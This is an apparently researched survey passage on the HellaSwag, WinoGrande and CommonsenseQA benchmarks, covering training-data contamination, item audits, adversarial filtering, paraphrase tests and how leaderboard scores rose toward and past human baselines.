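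Google trained Gemini Ultra and the smaller Gemini Pro for an additional hundred steps on web pages that matched HellaSwag's training set. Ultra's validation score rose from 87.8% to 96.0%, and Pro's rose from 84.7% to 89.6%. The comparison is not exact, because the models were given ten worked examples for the lower scores and one for the higher scores. But a hundred steps are far too few to teach a model much about everyday life. Google concluded that HellaSwag scores depend on what is in the pretraining data, and published only the lower figures in its main comparison.

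The WikiHow items are especially exposed to this, because their right endings are real passages from public web pages. A model may have read the original article without ever having seen the test. Estimates of the overlap differ enormously:

- For Llama 2, Meta flagged 8.4% of the items. *Llama 2* (2023) names HellaSwag as one of only two benchmarks whose scores seemed to benefit from contamination.
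- *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) flagged 8.3% by a different method. It found that Llama 2's largest version did about 7 points better on items whose question and answer both appeared online.
- For Llama 3, Meta counted 85% of the items as contaminated. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) estimates that the overlap raised the scores by 14 to 15 points.

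Much of the difference probably comes from how the checks defined a match, since the Llama 3 check counted matches of eight tokens and the Llama 2 check required at least ten. The 14-point estimate is also probably too high. It is the gap between the score on all items and the score on clean ones, and Meta chose the definition of "clean" that made this gap largest, following a procedure from *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024). If the clean 15% came mostly from the video captions, part of the gap would be unrelated to memorization, because models generally do worse on those items.

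### An audit of the items

Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, looked for faults in all 10,042 items of the public validation set. They gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model a list of possible faults and told it which ending was supposed to be right. Two people independently checked 100 of the items.

| Fault | Video captions | WikiHow | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
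| Language errors in the question | 46.1% | 23.6% | 30.9% |
| Language errors in the right ending | 17.3% | 27.3% | 24.1% |
| Language errors in a wrong ending | 54.6% | 75.2% | 68.6% |
| At least one wrong ending that is implausible in itself | 67.8% | 93.3% | 85.1% |
| More than one good ending | 11.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |
| A wrong ending that is better than the intended one | 1.7% | 0.9% | 1.1% |

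One implausible ending is a suggestion to improve the colour of a car seat by using "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats". A model can reject this ending without knowing the question. But an item counts towards the 85.1% if just one of its wrong endings is implausible, and the other two may be sensible.

The human check supports the figures for language errors fairly well, but not two of the most striking figures, 85.1% and 8.0%. The two people agreed on whether a wrong ending was implausible for only 40 of the 100 items, which is less than chance would produce. Gemini agreed with one of them on 79 items and with the other on 47. When the people and Gemini listed additional good endings, their lists hardly overlapped. Both figures are therefore rough estimates of things people disagree about.

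The 8.0% affects the test's ceiling. If it is correct and each of these items has two equally good endings, a perfect system would miss half of them, or 4.0% of the test. It would also miss the 1.1% of items where an ending marked wrong is better, which puts the ceiling at about 95%, roughly what GPT-4 and people score. Gemini Ultra's 96.0% might then reflect a learned preference for the intended endings. If the 8.0% is too high, the best systems still have a few points to gain.

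The faults may explain less of the scores than their frequency suggests. Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, scored 62% on all items and 64% on the 85% with an implausible wrong ending, which implies roughly 50% on the other 15%. But about 70% of those other items come from the video captions, which are harder for every model in the audit, so implausible endings don't explain the whole gap.

### Taking the question away

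Chizhov and colleagues then removed the question and gave ten models only the four endings. On average, 68% of the models' choices stayed the same. They concluded that the question is not decisive in most items, and that HellaSwag cannot accurately measure commonsense reasoning.

The full results give a more favourable picture. These are the figures for Qwen 2.5 32B, scored by the probability of each ending:

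| Outcome | Share of items |
|---|---|
| Right with and without the question | 60% |
| Right only with the question | 24% |
| Right only without the question | 2% |
| The same wrong ending both times | 12% |
| Two different wrong endings | 3% |

The shares add up to 101% because of rounding. Qwen scored 60 + 24 = 84% with the question and 60 + 2 = 62% without it. Adding the question turned wrong answers right about twelve times as often as it turned right answers wrong. But Qwen could get 37 of its 59 points above chance from the endings alone. Replacing the question with "Lorem ipsum" filler text gave nearly the same result, 63%, so the score did not drop simply because text was missing.

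The 68% is a poor measure of how much the question matters, because a choice can stay the same for good reasons. A perfect reader might get 62% of the items right from the endings alone and all of them right with the question. At least 62% of this reader's choices would stay the same, even though the reader needed the question for the other 38%. The measure also fails to separate very different models. Pythia 1B, a weak model, kept the same choice on 71% of items, the same share as Qwen, but the question raised its score by only about 8 points. It often repeated the same wrong answer.

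The answer format also affects how much OLMo 2 32B seems to depend on the question. When scored by probability, the model got 87% with the question and 65% without it. When it wrote its choice instead, it got 86% and 50%.

It is less certain why the right ending stands out. Chizhov and colleagues blame the quality of the wrong endings. They argue against contamination, partly because models often repeated the same wrong choice, which memory of the answers would not explain. They also found that items whose answers stayed the same were no closer to HellaSwag's training set than other items. But this comparison does not test whether a model had read the WikiHow article that the right ending came from, which would make that ending more probable even without the question. The authors concede that they cannot rule out contamination for models whose training data are secret.

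The audit also produced BenCheck, a software package that runs such checks on other multiple-choice tests. It removes the question, compares the lengths of the options, looks for language errors, and replaces the right answer with "none of the above". Applied with the model Gemma 3 12B, it gave these scores:

| Benchmark | With the question | Without it | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 79.2% | 64.6% | 25% |
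| PIQA | 86.4% | 77.1% | 50% |
| *Global PIQA*, English part | 84.6% | 79.7% | 50% |
| WinoGrande | 58.9% | 49.8% | 50% |

Without the question, Gemma kept almost three quarters of its lead over chance on HellaSwag and PIQA, and even more on the carefully edited *Global PIQA*. Relying on the options is therefore not limited to HellaSwag, and correcting the language does not prevent it. On WinoGrande, where answers are usually a single word, the options alone did not help Gemma, though it did not do well on the full items either.

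### Changing the question

A model that understands why an ending is right should also be able to answer other questions about the same situation. *HellaSwag-Pro* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,600 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, and seven variants of each question. A language model drafted the variants and people checked them. In one original question, a woman walks to a barbell, bends down and grabs it, and the right ending is that she lifts it over her head.

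| Variant | What the model must do |
|---|---|
| Rewording | Answer the same question in different words |
| Reversal | Choose what happened before she lifted the barbell |
| Cause | Choose why she lifted it |
| Order | Put the sentences in the right order |
| Changed scenario | Choose what she does after deciding not to lift it |
| Negation | Choose what she will *not* do |
| Missing answer | Recognise that no ending fits, because she has postponed her workout |

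People scored 95.6% on the English originals and 96.0% on the variants. GPT-4o's score fell from 88.6% to 70.2%, and Qwen2.5-72B's from 72.0% to 47.8%. Rewording lowered scores only a little, but negation and changed scenarios caused more than half of the loss for almost all models.

The small effect of rewording is evidence against simple memorisation of the test. But Li and colleagues reworded only the context and the right ending, so a model that relied on oddities in the wrong endings could have done just as well.

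On negation, models averaged 9.0%, far below chance. The original right ending remained among the options, and models probably kept choosing it as if the word "not" were missing. This is a real failure, but the scoring made it more likely. Li and colleagues scored the open models by the probability of each ending, and the intended answer was the least plausible of the original endings. People rarely write that someone will not do something absurd, so even a model that handles negation correctly would give such a sentence a low probability.

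Other results support this explanation. On the English variants, open models averaged about 44% when scored by probability and about 62% when they saw three worked examples and reasoned in English before answering. The models all date from 2024 or earlier, so their results are weak evidence about current systems, which routinely reason at length before they answer.

### What HellaSwag still separates

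HellaSwag is saturated in practice for the best models. GPT-4 scored 95.3% in OpenAI's report and 92.3% when Google tested it through OpenAI's public interface with one worked example instead of ten. That 3-point difference is much larger than the roughly 0.6 points that chance in the choice of questions can explain near 95%, given the test's 10,000 or so items. The test could in principle still rank the best models if chance in the choice of questions were the only source of error.

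Developers of small models have practical reasons to use HellaSwag. Chizhov and colleagues criticize it but accept that it may give a "useful engineering signal", and they note that the developers of Gemma 3 and OLMo 3 still report it. Because it can be scored by probability, it works on models that have only been pretrained and cannot yet follow instructions. Small models are also far from the ceiling. The eight models with one to two billion parameters in the audit scored between 41% and 69%, and in that range a gap of about 1.4 points is enough to rule out luck.

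Scores also rise with model size within one family. On the original English items in *HellaSwag-Pro*, Qwen2.5 models scored 49.5% with 0.5 billion parameters, 61.8% with 3 billion, 68.5% with 14 billion and 72.0% with 72 billion. A sixfold increase from the smallest size added 12 points, while a fivefold increase from 14 billion added less than 4. These scores are lower than those in the audit, probably because the items and model versions differ, so they are comparable only with each other.

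Whether HellaSwag ranks small models by common sense is another matter. The audit's results for the eight small models make it possible to compare their rankings with and without the question:

| Model | With the question | Endings only |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 69% | 52% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66% | 48% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 62% | 47% |
| Granite 3.1 1B | 62% | 47% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 59% | 44% |
| Pythia 1B | 45% | 37% |
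| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 42% | 32% |
| PleIAs 1B | 41% | 34% |

The order is the same except for the last two, so a developer could rank these models almost as well without showing them the questions. Much of what separates the models is how well they recognise ordinary English prose, although the stronger ones do gain more from the question and may simply be better at both tasks. Weaker recognition of such prose would also explain why DeepSeek-R1 1.5B, a Qwen model that its developers had trained further on step-by-step reasoning, scored 24 points below the ordinary Qwen model of the same size. That training more likely moved it away from everyday text than removed so much of its common sense.

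## WinoGrande, the large replacement for the Winograd schemas

WinoGrande contains about 44,000 fill-in-the-blank problems in the style of Winograd schemas. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI published it in 2019, when the best programs scored about 90% on the original schemas. They paid online workers to write the problems and used a language model to filter out those it could solve too easily. The best model at release scored 79.1%, compared with 94% for people. Less than three years later, a fine-tuned Google model scored 96.1%.

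Sakaguchi and colleagues wanted to know whether models' high Winograd scores reflected common sense or artefacts in the dataset. They suspected that people who write many problems fall into habits without noticing. A model trained on thousands of these problems can learn such habits, even if no single problem reveals them. They therefore planned a larger set of problems and an automatic search for the habits.

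### How workers wrote and checked the problems

The workers wrote pairs of sentences that differ in a special word, and earned 40 cents a pair. In one pair, Robert wakes up at nine and Samuel at six, so he has "less" time to get ready for school in one sentence and "more" in the other. The finished problems have a blank in place of the pronoun, and the program chooses which name belongs there.

The researchers gave each worker a random WikiHow article, and the worker picked a word from it to use in both sentences of a pair. In trial runs, this made the topics much more diverse. Each sentence had to be 15 to 30 words long and share at least 70% of its words with the other sentence in the pair. Some pairs describe two people of the same gender who differ in a trait, feeling or role, and others describe two objects with different properties.

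The workers produced 77,000 sentences. Three other workers then checked each one, and the researchers kept it if it met three conditions:

- At least two of the three chose the intended answer.
- They agreed that one option was clearly more plausible.
- The words around the blank did not give the answer away by association.

About 53,000 sentences (68%) passed. At the rates the researchers paid, writing and checking would have cost about $22,000.

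### The AfLite filter

SWAG's makers had filtered their dataset by swapping wrong answers for harder ones. That was not possible here, because the two options are names that already appear in the sentence. Sakaguchi's team instead removed whole problems, with a method called AfLite:

1. Set aside 6,000 problems, fine-tune RoBERTa on them, and discard them.
2. Use this RoBERTa to convert each of the other 47,000 problems into an embedding, the list of numbers that represents the problem inside the model.
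3. Draw 10,000 problems at random and train a linear classifier on their embeddings. The classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and predicts the first or second option from the total.
4. Test the classifier on the problems outside the draw.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there are 64 classifiers, each with its own random draw.
6. For each problem, calculate the share of correct predictions among the classifiers tested on it.
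7. Remove the 500 problems with the highest shares, but only those with at least 75%.
8. Start again from step 3 with the remaining problems. Stop when fewer than 500 qualify for removal or fewer than 10,000 remain.

In the first round, about 50 of the 64 classifiers are tested on each problem. A problem that 45 of them get right (90%) is a candidate for removal, while one that 30 get right (60%) stays. The process took about 70 rounds, but each needed little computation because RoBERTa had to compute the embeddings only once.

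| Stage | Problems |
|---|---|
| Written by workers | 77,000 |
| Passed the workers' check | 53,000 |
| Entered the filter | 47,000 |
| Survived the filter | 12,282 |

The researchers divided the problems that passed the filter into 9,248 for training, 1,267 for validation and 1,767 for the final test. They then added about 31,700 of the rejected problems back to the training set, bringing it to 40,938. Rejected problems therefore make up more than three quarters of the training set but none of the test set.

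As evidence that the filter worked, Sakaguchi's team compared the embeddings of problems whose answer is the first option with those of problems whose answer is the second. Along the main direction of variation, AfLite reduced a measure of the difference between the two distributions from 2.53 to 0.12, where zero means they are identical. Removing problems at random left it at 2.51, and removing those with telltale words lowered it only to 2.42. But AfLite's large reduction was almost guaranteed, because it removes the problems that these embeddings separate, and the result does not show that a different model would find no artefacts.

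The filter also cannot detect why a problem is predictable. In one of the removed pairs, a monkey loves playing with balls but ignores blocks because he finds them either "exciting" or "dull". Sakaguchi's team call this an artefact, because a program can match two positive words, "loved" and "exciting". But a person would reason in much the same way, since it is common sense that animals play with things they find exciting. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020), a later paper on AfLite, presents the method's ability to remove artefacts nobody had identified beforehand as a strength. For the same reason, the method can also remove sound problems that RoBERTa has simply learned to solve.

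### The objections of the Winograd authors

Kocijan and colleagues, who include two founders of the original challenge, argue that many of the filtered problems are not Winograd schemas at all. They give three examples:

- A doctor diagnoses Justin with bipolar disorder and Robert with anxiety, and one of them has had "terrible nerves". The word "nerves" is associated with anxiety, so a program needs only to find the name next to "anxiety".
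- A waiter cannot cover round tables with square tablecloths because one of the two is square. The sentence itself contains the answer.
- George chooses knives over guns for a duel because one of them "could partially injure them". This one is hard to understand.

Sakaguchi's team gave BERT and RoBERTa only the text around the blank, and both scored close to chance, at 51.9% and 50.0%. This rules out simple associations with nearby words, but not with distant ones, such as the clue about Robert in the first example, which is at the other end of the text from the blank.

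Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the original schemas, had raised another complaint in early 2020. He said in MIT Technology Review's *AI still doesn’t have the common sense to understand human language* that many of the examples in the WinoGrande paper were "seriously flawed" and did not use pronouns the way English speakers do. Yejin Choi, who led the project, replied that people who speak English as a second language also make grammatical mistakes and are still understood. She said that if people can score 94% on these questions, machines should be able to as well.

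Choi's reply is a reasonable defence of the problems' difficulty, since a model that fails where people succeed is missing something. It is less convincing about what the test measures, because a low score might reflect trouble with clumsy sentences instead of a lack of common sense. The 94% figure for people is also favourable, since it comes from the majority vote of three workers on problems that had been kept because other workers agreed on them.

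*WinoWhat*, a later paper, reviewed all 1,267 validation problems and rejected 82 (6.5%) for bad grammar, answers that follow from association, or similar faults. One reader had doubts about another 22. By this count, faulty problems are a small minority, but there are enough of them to matter when the best systems are within a few points of a perfect score.

### Problems without a twin

AfLite filters each sentence separately, so it often removes one sentence of a pair and keeps the other. Sakaguchi's team reported that about a third of the problems left after filtering were missing their pair, but Kocijan's team counted 56%.

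Having only one sentence of a pair weakens the main safeguard of the original design. A program that relies on a cue other than the special word gets exactly one sentence in a complete pair right, but when twins are missing, it could be right more than half the time.

If the program is right on a share *s* of the problems without a twin, its expected score on the whole set is 0.44 × 0.5 + 0.56 × *s*. That is 55.6% if *s* is 60%. If *s* is 100%, it is 78%, the most a program could score without responding to the special word.

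The filter can even create such cues. Suppose something in the first half of a sentence leads most of the classifiers to choose Robert in both versions. They get one version right, so AfLite removes it, and they get the other wrong, so it stays. The remaining problems then tend to have the opposite answer from the one the cue suggests, and a model can score higher by learning to choose against the cue. AfLite partly corrects for this, because the classifiers in later rounds train on the remaining problems and can detect the reversed cue. But they can do so only if RoBERTa's embeddings represent it in a simple form, and a larger model might detect cues that they miss.

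The missing twins also limit pair scoring, which is possible only on the 44% of problems that still come in pairs.

### How much practice the scores depend on

On the filtered test, older methods scored at chance. A program that searched the web for evidence got 49.6%, and Trinh and Le's combined language models got 50.9%. After fine-tuning on the full training set, BERT scored 64.9% and RoBERTa 79.1%.

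The researchers also trained RoBERTa on random samples of the training set. A few months later Lin, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *TTTTTackling WinoGrande Schemas*, did the same with the 3-billion-parameter version of Google's T5:

| Training problems | RoBERTa | T5 |
|---|---|---|
| 160 | 50.4% | 68.3% |
| 640 | 58.6% | 70.5% |
| 2,558 | 67.6% | 77.6% |
| 10,234 | 74.7% | 82.4% |
| 40,938 | 79.1% | 84.6% |

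Training alone raised RoBERTa's accuracy on WinoGrande by 29 points. Sakaguchi's team estimated that the model would need more than 118,000 training problems to match human accuracy. On the original Winograd schemas, it reached 83.1% after training on fewer than 2,000 problems from the DPR dataset.

T5's lead was largest with the smallest sample. It had about eight times as many parameters as RoBERTa, and Lin's team could not rule out that size alone explained the improvement. T5's pretraining may also have helped, because its developers had mixed in the GLUE and SuperGLUE tasks, and both collections include versions of the Winograd schemas. T5 scored 60.8% on the validation set before any training on WinoGrande.

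Lin and colleagues thought the high scores might mean that WinoGrande still contains artefacts that stronger models can exploit, or that the models are making real progress. Real progress would challenge the common assumption that people rarely write common sense down. They suggested that perhaps someone really has written about "trying to stuff a tuba in a backpack".

According to a footnote in the WinoGrande paper, RoBERTa scored at chance on the filtered test when it was trained only on the 9,248 training problems that AfLite had kept. It scored 74.7% when trained on 10,234 problems drawn from the whole training set, most of which AfLite had removed as suspect. RoBERTa therefore learned to solve the filtered test mainly from the removed problems.

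The removed problems helped RoBERTa on the test, so it must have learned something from them that works there. One explanation is that some of the shortcuts survive in the test, which would mean the filter missed artefacts. The other is that many of the removed problems were sound and trained RoBERTa to apply what it had already learned, which would mean the filter discarded good problems because they were easy. Both may be partly true.

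### From 79% to 96%

Because the number of training examples affects accuracy so much, WinoGrande's official ranking uses the area under the learning curve instead of accuracy after full training. This favors systems that do well with few examples. The area is in effect an average of the five scores in the table, with the first and last given half weight. For T5 it is (68.3/2 + 70.5 + 77.6 + 82.4 + 84.6/2) / 4, or 76.7. The same calculation gives RoBERTa 66.4. Papers often quote the area next to accuracies on other tests, which makes the same system seem to have two different scores on WinoGrande.

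| Date | System | Accuracy after full training | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | RoBERTa | 79.1% | 66.4 |
| March 2020 | T5, 3 billion parameters | 84.6% | 76.7 |
| May 2020 | UnifiedQA, 11 billion | 89.4% | 85.7 |
| March 2021 | UNICORN, 11 billion | 91.3% | 86.6 |
| February 2022 | ST-MoE, 269 billion | 96.1% | |
| | People, majority of three | 94.0% | |

UnifiedQA and UNICORN both started from the largest T5 model and trained it on other question-answering datasets before training it on WinoGrande. Khashabi, Min and colleagues (2020) trained UnifiedQA on eight datasets in four formats: finding the answer in a passage, writing it freely, choosing among options, and answering yes or no. The datasets included reading comprehension, school science and questions about stories, but no pronoun problems.

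Training on the eight datasets made little difference on WinoGrande. Khashabi and colleagues report 85.7 for UnifiedQA and 84.9 for the same T5 model without that training. These figures appear to be areas under the learning curve, not accuracies, since the same table gives RoBERTa 67.5. Even without the extra training, the larger T5 scored about 8 points higher than the 3-billion-parameter version, although the two teams also set up the task differently. Most of the rise in accuracy from 84.6% to 89.4% therefore probably came from the larger model.

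### UNICORN and the RAINBOW collection

Lourie, Le Bras and colleagues (2021), in *UNICORN on RAINBOW*, asked whether training on one commonsense test helps with another. They grouped six multiple-choice tests into a collection called RAINBOW. They trained a medium-sized T5 model, with 770 million parameters, on five of the tests together and then on the sixth alone. The table compares the results with those of the same model trained only on the sixth.

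| Test | What the model chooses | Trained on this test only | Trained on the other five first |
|---|---|---|---|
| αNLI | The best explanation linking the start and end of a story | 77.8% | 79.5% |
| CosmosQA | An answer about an everyday narrative | 81.9% | 83.2% |
| HellaSwag | The ending of a short scene | 82.8% | 83.0% |
| PIQA | The better way to do a physical task | 80.2% | 82.2% |
| Social IQa | A person's likely motive or reaction | 73.8% | 75.5% |
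| WinoGrande | The name that fills the blank | 77.0% | 78.7% |

All six scores improved, by up to 2 points. The gain on WinoGrande, about 22 of 1,267 problems, could be chance on its own, but chance is a less likely explanation for gains on all six tests. The benefit was greater when training examples were scarce. On CommonsenseQA, a test outside the collection, a model also trained on RAINBOW needed only about 5,000 examples to reach the score that otherwise required about 10,000.

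The order of training mattered more than the choice of datasets. When the researchers trained the model on all six tests at once, with no final stage on WinoGrande alone, its WinoGrande score fell to 72.1%. Training first on GLUE instead of the RAINBOW tests gave 77.7%, and training first on SuperGLUE gave 77.6%. Both scores were a point below RAINBOW's, but T5 had already seen GLUE and SuperGLUE in pretraining.

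Lourie and colleagues also tried knowledge graphs, databases that store everyday facts as links between concepts. They concluded that commonsense tests transfer well to one another while knowledge graphs do not. However, they trained on the graphs and the target test at the same time, a method that had also worked poorly for the tests. With that method, training on a graph called ATOMIC gave better results than training on the other RAINBOW tests for four of the six tests, including WinoGrande, where the score was 78.2%. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence for test questions over facts than their conclusion suggests, and they note that training in stages might change the result.

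UNICORN scaled the method up to the 11-billion-parameter T5. The model was trained on all six tests together and then on each one separately. WinoGrande needed its own version because its leaderboard limits how many of its problems a model may have seen. That version was trained on the other five tests first and then on WinoGrande.

UNICORN set records on eight commonsense tests. It scored 93.9% on HellaSwag two years before GPT-4 scored 95.3%, and well above the 85.6% that OpenAI later listed for the best system tuned for that test. On WinoGrande, it came within three points of human accuracy. Kocijan's team saw little progress in commonsense reasoning over the same period, so they took this result as a sign that WinoGrande had been hard for machines only briefly.

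The next record passed the human baseline. In *ST-MoE*, Zoph, Bello and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a model with 269 billion parameters that uses only some of them for each token, so it needs about as much computation to run as an ordinary model with 32 billion. OpenCodePapers' list of published results, *common sense reasoning on winogrande*, gives its score as 96.1%. That would be 37 more correct answers on the 1,767 test problems than the workers' majority vote.

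Models without fine-tuning scored lower. On the same list, GPT-4 scored 87.5% and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, from 2024, scored 88.5%, both with five worked examples in the prompt. CompassMTL, a 2022 model trained on many tasks and with only 567 million parameters, reached 90.5%. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus were far more capable than CompassMTL in almost every other respect, so among these systems a higher WinoGrande score is a poor guide to general ability.

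### WinoGrande as training data for other tests

Sakaguchi's team also used WinoGrande to train models for other benchmarks. Besides the gain on the original Winograd sentences, RoBERTa improved on several related tests, sometimes without any practice on the test itself:

| Training data for RoBERTa | DPR | COPA |
|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande only | 92.5% | 84.4% |
| The test's own training set only | 91.7% | 86.4% |
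| WinoGrande, then the test's own training set | 93.1% | 90.6% |
| People | 95.2% | 99.0% |

The transfer from WinoGrande to DPR is unsurprising, because their problems have almost the same form. Transfer in the other direction was much weaker. After training on DPR, RoBERTa scored 58.9% on WinoGrande, about what it scored after training on 640 of WinoGrande's own problems.

COPA is more interesting because its questions take a different form. The model is given an event and must choose which of two statements is the more likely cause or effect. Sakaguchi's team took the improvement on COPA as a sign that WinoGrande can teach more widely useful commonsense knowledge. But COPA has only 400 training questions in their set-up, so some of the gain may come from extra practice in choosing the more plausible of two options. They also warned that the improvements might partly reflect artefacts in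 the older datasets, and left it to later research to separate this effect from gains in commonsense knowledge.

### Paraphrasing the problems

If a model solves a WinoGrande problem by understanding it, rewording the problem should make little difference. *WinoWhat* tested this in 2025 by rewriting the validation set so that the blank always comes at the end. For example, the trophy sentence might become "The trophy doesn't fit into the suitcase because of the large size of the ___."

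Five language models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, each proposed a rewording. The researchers chose the best one for each problem and corrected 433 by hand. They then tested 18 models from five families:

| Model family | Original wording | Paraphrase | Average drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 1, 7 to 65 billion parameters | 70–77% | 58–67% | 11.5 |
| Llama 2, 7 to 70 billion | 69–78% | 58–70% | 9.7 |
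| OPT, 1.3 to 66 billion | 60–69% | 53–58% | 9.8 |
| Gemma 2, 2 to 27 billion | 66–74% | 56–68% | 8.3 |
| Pythia, 1 to 12 billion | 54–63% | 52–53% | 7.3 |

Every model did worse on the paraphrases. The largest Gemma 2 model's score of 66% on the original wording looks like a technical problem, because the smallest scored higher and Google had reported 83.7% for the largest.

Memorisation was an obvious possibility, so the researchers searched the pretraining text of the two model families whose data they could obtain. They found none of the validation problems in Pythia's training text. Yet as the Pythia models grew, their scores on the original wording rose from 54% to 63%, while their scores on the paraphrases stayed at about 52%. In a public reconstruction of LLaMA 1's training text, the researchers found 22 problems, mostly quoted in academic papers. Even if LLaMA had solved all 22 from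 memory and would otherwise have guessed, this would have added less than one percentage point to its score. The researchers found no significant difference between its accuracy on those 22 and on the rest.

They also paraphrased 100 problems from WinoGrande's test set, whose answers have never been public, and 100 of the original Winograd sentences, which appear on many websites. The 18 models' scores fell by an average of about 9 points on the private problems, about the same as on the validation set, and by about 24 points on the Winograd sentences. Memorization may therefore have helped the models with the Winograd sentences, but it can hardly explain the drop on WinoGrande. The search for copies could still have missed reworded copies, and developers may have used the problems in later stages of training.

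The researchers concluded that WinoGrande makes models' reasoning look better than it is. But they changed the scoring as well as the wording. For the original problems, they filled the blank with each name in turn and compared the probabilities of the words after it, a method called partial scoring that Trinh and Le had introduced. In the paraphrases nothing follows the blank, so they compared the probabilities of the names themselves.

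They consider this the fairer measure because it tests directly which name fits the context. But it brings back the bias towards common words that partial scoring was meant to avoid, and it penalises names of several tokens because the researchers did not correct for length. Neither bias changes with the special word, so both pull scores towards 50% regardless of the model's knowledge.

Some of the paraphrases may also be worse than the original sentences. Three people checked a sample of 100, and only 85 were accepted by all three. If the other 15% were so poor that a model could only guess, a model that scored 78% on the original wording would lose about 4 points, half of the 8 points that the largest Llama 2 model lost. However, a single objection does not make a sentence unusable.

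The paper's main results do not include a human score on the paraphrases, which would show how much harder they are than the originals. *HellaSwag-Pro* did test people on its altered questions, and people scored as well on those as on the originals. In that study, simple rewording lowered the models' scores only slightly.

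## CommonsenseQA and the use of the source from which it was built

CommonsenseQA has about 12,000 five-option questions, which online workers wrote from entries in ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts. In 2021, three years after the dataset's release, a Microsoft system that looked up facts in ConceptNet passed the human baseline. Part of its gain may have come from detecting which options the workers had taken from ConceptNet and which they had made up. Many of the listed answers are also disputable, so even a reader with perfect common sense would probably score well below 100%.

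### From a database entry to a question

ConceptNet stores each fact as two concepts joined by a named relation, such as "gambler", "CapableOf" and "lose money". Speer, Chin and Havasi (2016) report in *ConceptNet 5.5* that the facts come from experts, crowdsourcing and games designed to collect knowledge.

Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2018), in *CommonsenseQA*, wanted questions that word association alone would not answer. They therefore grouped ConceptNet's facts in threes that share a first concept and a relation. In one group, the relation "AtLocation" links "river" to "waterfall", "bridge" and "valley". Workers turned each group into questions in four steps:

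1. A worker saw "river" and the three linked concepts, but not the name of the relation.
2. The worker wrote three questions about a river, each with a different one of the three concepts as its only right answer. The one for "waterfall" asks where on a river you could catch water in an upright cup on a sunny day.
3. The worker added two more wrong options to each question, one from ConceptNet with the same relation and one invented. For the waterfall question, these were "pebble" and "mountain".
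4. Two other workers tried to answer the question. It stayed in the dataset if at least one of them chose the intended answer.

The answer choices for the finished question are waterfall, bridge, valley, pebble and mountain. The two related questions share the first three choices, but their correct answers are "bridge" and "valley". Workers wrote 16,242 questions, of which 12,247 are in the dataset.

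The closely related options account for much of the difficulty. BERT scored 55.9% on the finished questions, but 92.3% when the researchers replaced the wrong options with random concepts from ConceptNet.

### From 56% to the human baseline

BERT had the best score in the original paper, 55.9%, ahead of GPT's 45.5% and far above the 20% expected by chance. The human baseline of 88.9% comes from the majority vote of five workers on 100 questions, so its standard error is about 3 points. Talmor and colleagues estimated that BERT would reach only about 75% with 100,000 training questions, ten times as many as the dataset provides.

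Better models passed 75% without the extra questions. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Human Parity on CommonsenseQA*, list these test scores from the official leaderboard:

| System | Single model | Several models combined |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 72.1% | 72.5% |
| T5 | 78.1% | |
| UnifiedQA | 79.1% | |
| ALBERT with facts from ConceptNet (KCR) | 79.5% | |
| DEKCOR, with a knowledge graph and a dictionary | 80.7% | 83.3% |
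| KEAR, the Microsoft system | 86.1% | 89.4% |
| People | | 88.9% (majority of five) |

The claim of human parity is based on a half-point lead by a voting ensemble of 39 models. The human baseline is too uncertain for these scores to show whether KEAR performed better or worse than people.

KEAR leaves the language model's design unchanged and gives it more to read. For each of the five options, it adds three kinds of text to the question:

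- **A fact from ConceptNet.** If the database links the question's main concept to the option, KEAR uses that link. Otherwise it takes the highest-scoring fact that begins with the option.
- **Dictionary definitions.** KEAR copies the first Wiktionary definition of the question's main concept and of the option.
- **Similar questions.** A keyword search finds up to ten training questions, which KEAR adds along with their right answers. They come from CommonsenseQA alone or from a pool of up to 17 datasets.

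The model then scores each option, and the highest score wins. Xu and colleagues measured what each source added for three models related to BERT:

| Added text | ELECTRA | DeBERTa | DeBERTaV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.1% | 83.8% | 84.6% |
| ConceptNet facts | 85.2% | 86.4% | 86.7% |
| Dictionary definitions | 83.8% | 84.0% | 85.1% |
| Similar questions | 84.0% | 86.4% | 87.1% |
| All three | 88.7% | 90.8% | 91.2% |

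For DeBERTaV3, the separate gains from the three sources add up to 5.1 points, but together the sources added 6.6. The sources also overlap, because the search for similar questions matches ConceptNet facts and definitions as well as the wording of the question. The gain from that search may therefore depend partly on ConceptNet.

These scores are from the validation set, which seems easier than the test set. DeBERTaV3 with all three sources fell from 91.2% to 86.1% on the test set, and RoBERTa, which used no outside text, fell from 76.7% to 72.1%. Validation scores from later papers are therefore not directly comparable with KEAR's 89.4%.

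### What ConceptNet gives away

In each question, four of the five options have the same ConceptNet relation to the main concept. The worker invented the fifth, which usually has no such link.

One of Xu and colleagues' examples asks what has a surface with many sides. The options are tetrahedron, object, geometry problem, lake and triangle, and ConceptNet links "surface" to the first four. Xu and colleagues write that ConceptNet helps to rule out the triangle, which has no surface. But ConceptNet links the lake to "surface" in the same way as the tetrahedron, so the links cannot help the model choose among those four. The missing link is mainly a sign that a worker made up the option "triangle".

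TAU NLP's official *CommonsenseQA LeaderBoard* allows systems to use ConceptNet but marks those that do with an asterisk. Its note warns that the database may help a system filter out the invented option, "potentially reducing the problem to a 4-way multi-choice".

By a rough calculation, ruling out the invented option could explain the whole gain from ConceptNet, unless the models chose that option less often than the other wrong ones. Without outside text, DeBERTaV3 got 15.4% of the validation questions wrong. If it chose each of the four wrong options equally often, it chose the invented one on about 3.9% of the questions. Ruling out that option could then add up to 3.9 points, and ConceptNet added 2.1. For DeBERTa and ELECTRA, the limits are about 4 and 4.5 points, and the gains were 2.6 and 3.1. Testing the models on only the four linked options would help to settle whether elimination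 explains the gain.

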